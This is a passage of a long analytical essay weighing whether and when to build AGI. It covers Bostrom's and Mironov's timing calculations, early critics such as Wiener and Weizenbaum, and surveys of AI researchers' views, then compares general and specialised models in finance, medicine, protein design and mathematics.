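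The calculation also depends on each person's chance of living until AGI arrives. The assumed chance of living another 3 years is 99.5% for the 30-year-old and 90% for the 75-year-old. For another 15 years, the assumed chances are 98% and one in three.

| | AGI in 3 years | AGI in 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old: chance that AGI kills her | 20% | 5% |
| 30-year-old: chance that she lives to get the cure | 16% | 19% |
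| 75-year-old: chance that AGI kills him | 18% | 2% |
| 75-year-old: chance that he lives to get the cure | 14% | 6% |

The 30-year-old does better by waiting on both counts. Her chance of a cure would rise even if the delay only reduced the risk of extinction from 20% to 18%. The 75-year-old is more than twice as likely to get the cure if AGI comes early, even assuming the later AGI is perfectly safe, because he probably won't live to see it.

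Early AGI is also about ten times as likely to kill him, so his choice depends on how much he would gain from a cure. Suppose he can ordinarily expect to live 12 more years now, 10 more at 78 and 4 more at 90. Apart from any cure, early AGI then shortens his life by about three years on average, but it raises his chance of a cure by eight percentage points. It increases his expected years of life only if cured people live more than about 36 years after the cure. A cure for ageing might give them that long, but a cure for cancer alone would not.

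On Mironov's numbers, someone who counts future generations should clearly wait. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 745 million over the 12 extra years of waiting. Early AGI has a 16% chance of preventing most of those deaths, so it would save at most about 120 million expected lives. Waiting reduces the chance of extinction by 15 percentage points, which would save about 1.2 billion expected lives among the 8.2 billion people alive today, and another 15 billion if extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives. Early AGI would give humanity a better chance of survival only if the extra 12 years carried more than about a 16% risk of extinction from something else.

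*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects that nobody can predict the effects of present choices over a billion years. That is a good reason to distrust precise claims about the far future, but the calculation relies only on the prediction that extinction would leave no future people.

A ruler or chief executive might choose differently from everyone else because, as Mironov points out, they run the same 20% risk of death but could gain enormous power if AGI obeyed them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that selfish actors should accept greater risks than humanity should. Safety research might then encourage them to launch sooner by making the launch less likely to kill them.

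### Bostrom's argument against a long delay

Nick Bostrom did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, so his recent paper surprised some of his admirers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ordinary mortality. Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive now.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence would keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the risk would have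 to be below 33%. If people also had only a one in five chance of getting those years, as in Mironov's example, it would have to be below 9%.

The more useful model allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom derives the best delay, in years, as

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial risk of catastrophe, *r* is the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Mironov's risk falls from 20% to 5% in 12 years, or by about 11% a year. For a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommend waiting just eight months.

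That answer depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1 divided by 40 years, so in his model 2.5% of people die each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The actual rate is lower because most people with decades left to live don't die in the next few years. With that rate, the same formula gives an optimal delay of about 11 years, or slightly less because people age. So on Bostrom's own terms, the case against a delay like Mironov's is much weaker than it appears from his table.

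Bostrom also considers a version in which life after superintelligence is twice as good and people discount the future by 3% a year. In that version, the best choice at the same level of risk is to launch immediately, and correcting the death rate extends the wait only to a little over two years. So someone who expects superintelligence to make life much better and is impatient for it has a reason to hurry even if few people die in the meantime.

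Bostrom suggests moving quickly until AGI is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it, because he expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. Aguirre would stop earlier, because a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others may steal it. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are only months apart, so none of them could pause alone for long.

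A pause could also fail to make AI safer. Bostrom warns that it could drive the work into secret military programmes, or become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance dangerously fast when the pause ended. But he accepts that if medicine greatly slowed ageing without AGI, people could afford to wait decades, though he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

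He thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and more to gain. For the poor, this assumes they would receive the benefits. Mironov describes a possible future in which the owners of AI no longer need anyone's labour and the poor stay poor forever.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's whole approach in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Bostrom apparently told a reader of the paper that he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct stance. Häggström still thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first.

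Häggström criticises Bostrom most for saying nothing about consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, which is a more exact version of the statement's second condition. A worldwide vote would give the 75-year-old a say, but younger people would greatly outnumber him, and if they chose to wait, he would probably die before AGI arrived.

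## Whether researchers have examined the assumption

Olle Häggström and Nick Bostrom disagree in print about when anyone should build superintelligence and who should consent to it, so it is false that nobody has asked whether general AI is worth building. The charge that its desirability goes unexamined has more truth if it means that people mostly asked how to make AI safe, or that the doubters had no power over the decision. Critics could also mean that nobody asked those who would have to live with the result, but that is less about researchers than about who ought to decide.

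### Early doubters

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), raised the question before artificial intelligence had a name. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the leader of the American car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories could put huge numbers of people out of work, and offered his help. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interrupt it, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

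In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning what people typed into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers ought not to do some jobs, such as a judge's, even if they can. He also questioned the purpose of a US Defense Department project that paid several laboratories to build machines that understood speech. He learned that the Navy hoped to use them to control ships by voice. He could think of no pressing human problem that they would solve, but he saw that they would make it much easier to monitor telephone calls.

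Weizenbaum asked about one technology the question that critics say the field skipped, and it proved hard to answer. He was right about surveillance, but he didn't foresee users like Daron Acemoglu, who has dictated his work since injuring his arms. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth summer study, reviewed Weizenbaum's book and called it moralistic and incoherent. In this bad-tempered exchange, two of the field's best-known researchers argued publicly about whether some kinds of AI should exist.

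Philip Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s, explained in a 1997 essay why such arguments rarely got far inside the field. He wrote that researchers would take an ordinary word such as "planning", give it a technical meaning, and treat a working program as evidence that they had understood planning. They expected critics to reply with a better program, but a critic who doubts that a machine should exist can't make that point by building it.

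In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered whether it would be better for superintelligence to arrive sooner or later, and recommended delaying dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. But he thought humanity would eventually develop every important technology unless research more or less stopped, which gives more reason to ask when to build superintelligence than whether to build it. By contrast, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some research altogether, including work towards robots that could replace them. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that risks creating conscious machines, because they might suffer.

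The field of AI promised too much several times and lost its funding and reputation each time, according to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, which is partly why philosophers such as Bostrom took up the subject.

Much of the recent argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites popular with people who worry about AI. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, wrote there that people who thought AI might kill everyone had worked hard to make it safe but done very little to slow it down. Many assumed that slowing it was impossible. Grace replied that societies have held back many technologies that could have been profitable, such as human cloning.

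The following September the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire, because researchers learn to control AI by experimenting on better models, and because AI would leap ahead suddenly when the pause ended, which Bostrom also warns about. Holly Elmore argued for a pause and went on to lead a group that campaigns for one. These debates were detailed and often very good, but most people on both sides took for granted that AGI would be wonderful if it were safe, so they examined the timing much more closely than the goal.

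### What research papers give as their purpose

The views of a few prominent doubters don't show what most researchers think about when they choose a project. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence, noting what the writers praised about their own work, how they justified the project, and whether they mentioned possible harm.

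Of the 100 papers, 68 mentioned no need in society. Another 17 named a need without explaining how the work would meet it, and only four rigorously connected the work to a need. Two papers referred to possible harm, one of them only in passing. Ninety-six papers praised performance and 89 praised generalization, but none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

The 89% figure for generalization doesn't show that 89% of these researchers wanted AGI. In machine learning the word usually means that a system works on data it hasn't seen before, which matters as much for a tumour detector as for a chatbot. Conference papers are also short, and a faster way to train neural networks may have hundreds of uses, too many to list. Birhane and colleagues didn't compare the papers with influential ones in other fields, such as chemistry, where discussion of social need might be just as rare.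 The newest papers date from 2019, the year before NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, began asking for statements about a paper's broader impact.

The study is therefore good evidence about the years just before the current boom, when leading researchers could justify a method by its usefulness to other researchers and leave others to decide what it was for. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would call this generality debt.

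Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended part of this result in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, which used lists of telltale words to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Abstracts in AI subfields such as computer vision again stressed performance, generalizability and novelty, whereas those in operating systems stressed efficiency. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for how often researchers discussed harm, so they don't replicate the most striking finding. Their method is also cruder, since Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling and found that it missed subtly expressed values.

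### Asking how to build it safely

When AI researchers did discuss the long term, they usually started by imagining that they had succeeded. In 2008 the president of AAAI commissioned a panel to consider when AI might succeed and address the challenges and opportunities that would follow. For Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom and Müller surveyed the 100 most cited people in the field about progress towards its original goals and the likely impact of reaching them (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The question about impact came closer to asking whether the goals were worth having, since an impact can be bad.

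*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out research that would help AI systems do what people want, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey sent to 92 experts, with 50 statements about what AGI laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and bring in outside auditors. Someone who thought AGI laboratories should not exist could have agreed with all of this.

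Researchers who study how to build AI safely can end up asking whether to build it. By 2025, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the three people who wrote the 2016 research priorities, supported the call to prohibit superintelligence. Researchers who can't find a way to make AI safe have good reason to question building it, but finding one wouldn't show whether anyone needs it.

The companies' publications have the same gap. Altman and Amodei have given reasons for building general AI, and Amodei's are quite detailed, but both men were already running laboratories when they wrote their essays. The companies' formal procedures deal with how to proceed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties a model's required safeguards to its dangerous capabilities but doesn't include a test of whether a more general model is worth having.

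Altman directly addressed whether AGI is desirable, though in only one sentence, in "Planning for AGI and beyond", an essay OpenAI published in February 2023. He wrote that the benefits of AGI are so great that stopping its development forever is neither possible nor desirable, and that society and the developers therefore have to work out how to get it right. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, written before OpenAI existed and later made public in their legal dispute, he said he had been thinking a lot about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, which is a separate question from whether people would want to stop it. He thought it was almost definitely impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop AI first.

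### What surveys have asked researchers

Surveys could show how many researchers want AGI, but few have asked, and the main ones all predate the advances of 2026.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Respondents agreed or disagreed with 32 statements, and 58% thought that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. That shows some interest in examining the question, but none of the statements was about whether AGI would be good.

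Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others in the field would answer. On average, they expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. An assumption may survive this way without much support, because people who privately doubt it may keep quiet if they think they are in a minority. However, the sample was small and lopsided. The 327 respondents who met the survey's criteria were about 5% of those eligible. Of these respondents, 58% were from the United States and 3% from China, and more than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter.

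AI Impacts ran a much larger survey in 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told respondents to assume that machines would one day outdo people at every task, and asked how good or bad the result would be. Of the respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more.

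Grace and colleagues also asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, if any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. The condition removed the fear that rivals would overtake anyone who slowed down, but researchers were still almost evenly split. The question covered only five years, and stopping was not an option.

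About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics have also objected to AI Impacts' funding links with effective altruism and to how it framed the questions.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. They asked about attitudes and worries instead of predictions, because they thought that asking for predictions hid researchers' uncertainty (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and four in ten opposed this.

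Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to want it developed quickly. Perhaps enthusiasts find it easier to believe that AGI is coming, or perhaps people see little point in resisting something they can't prevent. Either way, half the field calls AGI inevitable, which is awkward because there seems less reason to ask whether to build something that will arrive anyway.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people to name their biggest worry about AI. Misuse and misinformation came up far more often than extinction, which about 3% mentioned. One respondent complained that AI was aimed at the wrong goals, because it helped with intellectual tasks when they wanted it to do the laundry. The sample was mostly men (81%) and people working at universities or other research organisations (77%). It covered only people who had published in English, and fewer than 8% of those invited completed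 the survey. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents who called it inevitable may have had different systems in mind.

The strongest apparent support for the critics comes from AAAI's survey of 475 people. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% put designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. Respondents could reject putting AGI first and still want it built. Amodei, for example, could choose the majority's answer without changing his plans, since he also wants the benefits to outweigh the risks. In the same survey, 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

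The 77% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. For example, slightly over half answered the questions about machine reasoning, and most of the percentages that AAAI gives for ethics and safety correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160. About two thirds of all respondents worked in universities, and just over half worked in North America.

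Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest to asking the critics' question. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and asked 111 experts when people should build it. They could answer never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible.

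There was little consensus. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. These comparisons are very weak because Field's percentages imply that only about 14 respondents worked in industry and eight in AI safety. About a tenth of those invited replied, and people already interested in safety may have been the most willing to reply.

In Field's survey, people who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and those who never wanted it tended to disagree strongly. So even when experts could reject AGI, their answers followed their views on whether people could control it. Neither Field's survey nor the others included a question about what experts wanted AGI for, or whether they would be just as happy with a collection of specialised systems.

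### Whether the doubters had any power

Weizenbaum could publish a book but had no power to cancel the Defense Department's speech project. Researchers today have a similar complaint about companies. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 74% said private firms had too much influence over the field's direction, as did 58% of those who worked in industry. Most respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey also thought industry played too big a role in setting priorities. Among the influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19.

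In March 2023 an open letter asked whether humanity should develop minds that might replace it, and said that unelected technology leaders should not make that decision. It called on AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading developer announced a pause.

Biologists had more success in the 1970s. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and laboratories generally complied until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules the next year. Like AI researchers, the biologists mainly asked how to do the work safely, so they didn't examine its purpose any more deeply. But they ran many of the laboratories, and public funders could make the rules a condition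 of grants. Professors who sign letters about AI don't have this kind of control over companies with their own data centres.

Some of the people who asked, however, had power. Altman raised the question before he helped found OpenAI, and Amodei and several companies' chief scientists have since asked for the means to slow AI down. They say no company can stop the race alone. That argument is more convincing now than in 2015, when far fewer laboratories were pursuing AGI and deciding not to start another would have made more difference. Altman could have stayed out then, but he gave his prediction that AI was coming anyway as a reason to join.

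Researchers who resent the companies' influence don't necessarily want to give more people a say in choosing AI's goals. According to *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), the full report on O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, AI researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning in how people use AI more than in what researchers set out to build. Of the 3,718 people who named their greatest worry about AI, only about four mentioned the public's lack of a say.

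## Whether the benefits require general systems

None of these surveys asked researchers whether a collection of specialised systems would suffice in place of a general one. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that it would be better. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that people think of themselves as general because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but programs that are fairly easy to write can beat him, so he is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis has objected that the brain is general in another sense, since with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has enough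 of any of these. They are probably right, but most builders of general-purpose AI would be satisfied with a machine that had only the human range of abilities.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as a better goal, meaning AI that can learn to beat people at any task people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns. This is less of a break with AGI than their title suggests, because a system that can learn any human job is still extremely broad. They want a general way of learning that produces specialists, and they accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which use more computation tend to win. In their view, engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but the model should still specialize in proteins and not also learn unrelated tasks such as folding laundry.

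They leave open which tasks count as useful, which is the hardest part of choosing a goal. One of their technical arguments has also become less convincing. If a language model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error and almost no chance of getting through 1,000. But this assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, and AI agents now work productively for days.

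### No free lunch

Their main theoretical support is a family of results called the "no free lunch" theorems. In the best-known one, published in 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for prediction, which is easier to illustrate.

Suppose each day in a town is either wet or dry, and a forecaster who has seen two days must predict the third. There are eight possible three-day sequences. Always predicting the same weather as the day before is right in four of them (dry-dry-dry, wet-dry-dry, dry-wet-wet and wet-wet-wet), and always predicting a change is right in the other four. No rule can do better, because each pair of opening days appears twice among the eight, once followed by a wet day and once by a dry one.

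Real weather comes in spells. If each day has a 70% chance of repeating the one before, the first forecaster is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The theorem gives all eight sequences equal weight, which assumes that the past contains no information about the future. Under that assumption, a meteorologist who had studied this town for forty years would also get four out of eight. The theorem shows that a method succeeds by making correct assumptions about its problems, and a broad model can learn those too, so the theorem doesn't favour specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues use it fairly against anyone who promises a system that is best at everything computable, but the builders only need systems that work on the tiny, highly structured set of problems that people have.

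Their argument about limited resources is stronger. A developer who spreads a fixed budget over more tasks has less to spend on each. How much this matters depends on what the tasks have in common. Suppose each of ten tasks takes 100 hours of training, and 80 of those hours teach skills that all ten require, such as reading and arithmetic. Ten separate specialists need 1,000 hours, while one model that learns the shared skills once needs 280. The saving disappears if the tasks have nothing in common, and the single model does worse than the specialists if learning one task hurts performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer.

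Two recent experiments by overlapping teams in China suggest that teaching a general model about the shapes of proteins can either help or harm its other abilities. Both started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that retraining the whole model, mostly on protein tasks, lowered its score on 350 general questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a small add-on instead, using 12,000 short questions about 1,000 proteins, raised the model's average on ten reasoning tests from 45.1% to 48.3%. The gain vanished when the researchers scrambled the training answers, so the model had apparently learned something from the shapes themselves. But similar training did not improve one of Google's models. A single model can evidently both fold proteins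 and reason about other things, though the result depends on how much of the model engineers change and what data they use.

### Many services instead of one agent

Even if broad models are efficient, the world might not need broad agents. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued this in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. A service does a bounded task with fixed time and resources, delivers the result and stops. To develop a drug, one service might search the literature, another propose molecules, a third predict which are toxic and a fourth plan the experiments, with people choosing between options along the way. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could take on any task that came up. It would have the breadth of a general agent without any single system pursuing its own long-term plan. People could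 test each service against its task. The approach also fits well with Anthony Aguirre's proposal to restrict autonomy.

The usual reply is that agents will outcompete tools. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that an agent able to choose its own experiments learns faster than a tool that waits for data, and that a business with people in the loop will be slower than one without them.

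The second reason grows stronger as AI improves. Suppose an order for tiles takes 20 steps, the software needs a minute for each, and the importer spends ten minutes checking each result. The order takes 220 minutes with her checks and 20 without them. If the software becomes ten times faster, the order takes 202 minutes with her checks and two without them, so an unsupervised rival goes from being 11 times as fast as she is to about 100 times as fast. She may lose no business, because the tiles still take days to arrive from Portugal, but a currency trader who checked every step would.

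Drexler's services could also call one another without waiting for a person, which would remove most of the delay. But a chain of services that orders, pays and sells without human approval is hard to distinguish from the general agent it was supposed to replace. Bounded tasks still help, because a service that stops when it has finished is easier to inspect, but much of the safety in Drexler's scheme comes from the people who decide what happens between tasks. Branwen describes a pressure to remove those people. That pressure explains why companies may build autonomous agents anyway, but it is much weaker evidence that customers would be worse off without them.

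Developers now split large jobs into bounded tasks and give them to teams of agents, but the agents are often copies of one general model. Neither Drexler nor his critics quite expected this hybrid.

### What the early contests measured

AlphaFold is still the best example of a specialized system that delivered an enormous benefit. On language tasks, however, general systems outperformed specialized ones in early comparisons.

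In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, on text that was about half financial. Training took roughly 1.3 million hours of computing on graphics chips. The model beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tested GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On one set of questions about figures in company reports, it answered about 76% correctly, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

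The gap between specialized and general models was smaller in medicine. Med-PaLM 2, a general model that Google adapted to medical questions, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then got 90.2% from GPT-4 without retraining it. They picked helpful worked examples to show it, asked each question several times with the answer choices in a different order each time, and took the most common answer.

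These contests don't separate breadth from scale, though people often cite them as wins for breadth. OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on GPT-4 than Bloomberg could spend on a financial model. A fair test would give the same computation to a broad model and a narrow one, but hardly anyone has an incentive to pay for the narrow one. The contests also used exam questions and reports, which are very different from working with patients. They do show that a company with an ordinary budget may find its specialist model out of date within months.

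### Proteins in November 2026

OpenAI's recent work on protein design is the most direct comparison so far between general and specialized systems in a field that specialized systems had dominated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new protein shapes using only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. A partner laboratory tested 322 of these designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their target, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). More than half of the 35 bound the same target, and only one bound the hardest target.

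The general model didn't do the whole job. It designed the shapes, a specialised program worked out the sequences of amino acids that would fold into them, and other specialised programs helped choose which candidates to make. The comparison also favours the specialist on the face of it. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out. At those rates, a laboratory that wanted ten working proteins would have to make about 92 of GPT-6.2's designs or 53 of RFdiffusion's. (OpenAI says, reasonably, that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand and on what they count as binding.)

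On computer tests, the results depend heavily on the task:

| Task | OpenAI's general model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given feature | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches | about 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape, where 1 is a perfect match | 0.38 (internal model) | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

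The last two rows come from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The last task is predicting protein structures, which AlphaFold made famous, and general models are still very bad at it. The *Calpha* team asked four leading chatbots to write out the coordinates of proteins without any tools. They scored between 0.15 and 0.22, while a random shape scores about 0.14. Calpha scored 0.81 on one set of proteins because the team connected its language model to two specialised ones, but a purpose-built program called ESMFold still did better, with 0.87. Passing information through the language model never made the predictions more accurate, though it let users ask for them in English.

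That convenience is a large part of the benefit of breadth here. Each specialised program accepts particular inputs, and coordinating several takes expertise. With GPT-6.2, a researcher can switch from designing a protein to asking where a drug attaches by rewriting the prompt. OpenAI also thinks the model draws on mathematics, physics and chemistry when it reasons about shapes, which would support Hassabis's hope that broad models can combine distant fields. Nobody has tested this against a biology-only model given the same amount of computation. Scale clearly helps narrow models too. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* reports that larger versions of a specialised protein model improved predictably as the company gave them more protein data.

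The balance between specialised and general models is shifting quickly. In May 2026, NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* found that purpose-built tools still beat large biological models on specific tasks. By early November, a researcher had found that Anthropic's latest Claude models beat specialised ones at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. Some scientists suspect that general models partly reproduce their training data. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* reports that Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, says key stages still need specialised systems, and that the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

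So a pause on building ever broader models would not have stopped this kind of biology, but it would now slow some of it. OpenAI develops both general and specialized models. It sells GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model that it built on a general one.

### Small models that start from general ones

Other specialist models now start the same way, often on a much smaller scale. In 2024 the company Predibase took ten small open models and adapted each one separately to 31 tasks, such as classifying customer messages. The 310 adapted models beat GPT-4 by an average of ten percentage points. GPT-4 still did better on broader tasks, such as writing Python code. In an earlier demonstration, Predibase put the cost of adapting a model at under $8.

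Researchers at the chip maker Nvidia argued in 2025 that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents, because most of an agent's steps are repetitive and narrow. They estimated that running a model with about seven billion parameters costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion. That saving matters to a firm that processes a million invoices a month. The tile importer handles perhaps thirty and has a different problem every day, so a single chatbot suits her better.

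An invoice reader built from a general model can already process English and Portuguese and recognise an invoice, thanks to that model's broad training. This weakens the simplest argument for doing without general models, since many cheap specialised models are built from one. But the general model can be a small one that anyone can download. A company that wants a good invoice reader doesn't need the next frontier model, let alone an agent that can run its business.

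### Mathematics, and what a solved problem is worth

General systems have overtaken specialised ones most clearly in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, which needed up to three days for some problems. A year later the company's general model, with extra training in mathematics, reached the gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit.

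In September 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Thousands of copies worked in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Even 2,000 copies would have worked for a combined total of about 20 years, so the amount of computation mattered a great deal. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and a colleague had spent months developing, which OpenAI denied. If he is right, some of the credit belongs to two specialists, one of whom works for Anthropic.

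The October results are better evidence for the value of breadth. OpenAI gave a general model simple prompts about 4,000 open problems and released 722 papers, without building a separate system for each branch of mathematics. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist in Delhi, told The Indian Express in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* that companies spend millions of dollars' worth of computing power and energy on such proofs, and she doubted that ordinary academics would have comparable systems. A narrow tool, the proof checker Lean, was still important because OpenAI used it to verify some of the work.

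These are extraordinary achievements, but many mathematicians don't regard them as benefits. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A famous problem is valuable largely because solving it usually requires a new method that others can then use elsewhere. A company that wants to show what its model can do needs only the solution. The medallists wrote the declaration within a week, and Terence Tao, one of them, conceded that there had been no time to consult more widely (KIberblick's *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (2026)). More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration a week later.

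Tao has changed his mind about AI. He had been optimistic for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. He now worries that good open problems are running out, and that even a rumour of progress can prompt a company to solve a problem before the original project has taught anyone much. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that mathematicians may stop telling one another about promising ideas. *Slopocalypse*, a post on the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, complains more bluntly that academics earn credit by solving problems, and that OpenAI took as much of the credit as it could without supplying the understanding that the credit is meant to reward.

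In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas about what counts as understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on arguments too long for any one of them to absorb, and a whole community of them may have to interpret what AI produces. He may well be right about the long run, but 722 papers at once is still a lot of work to give a community that didn't ask for them.

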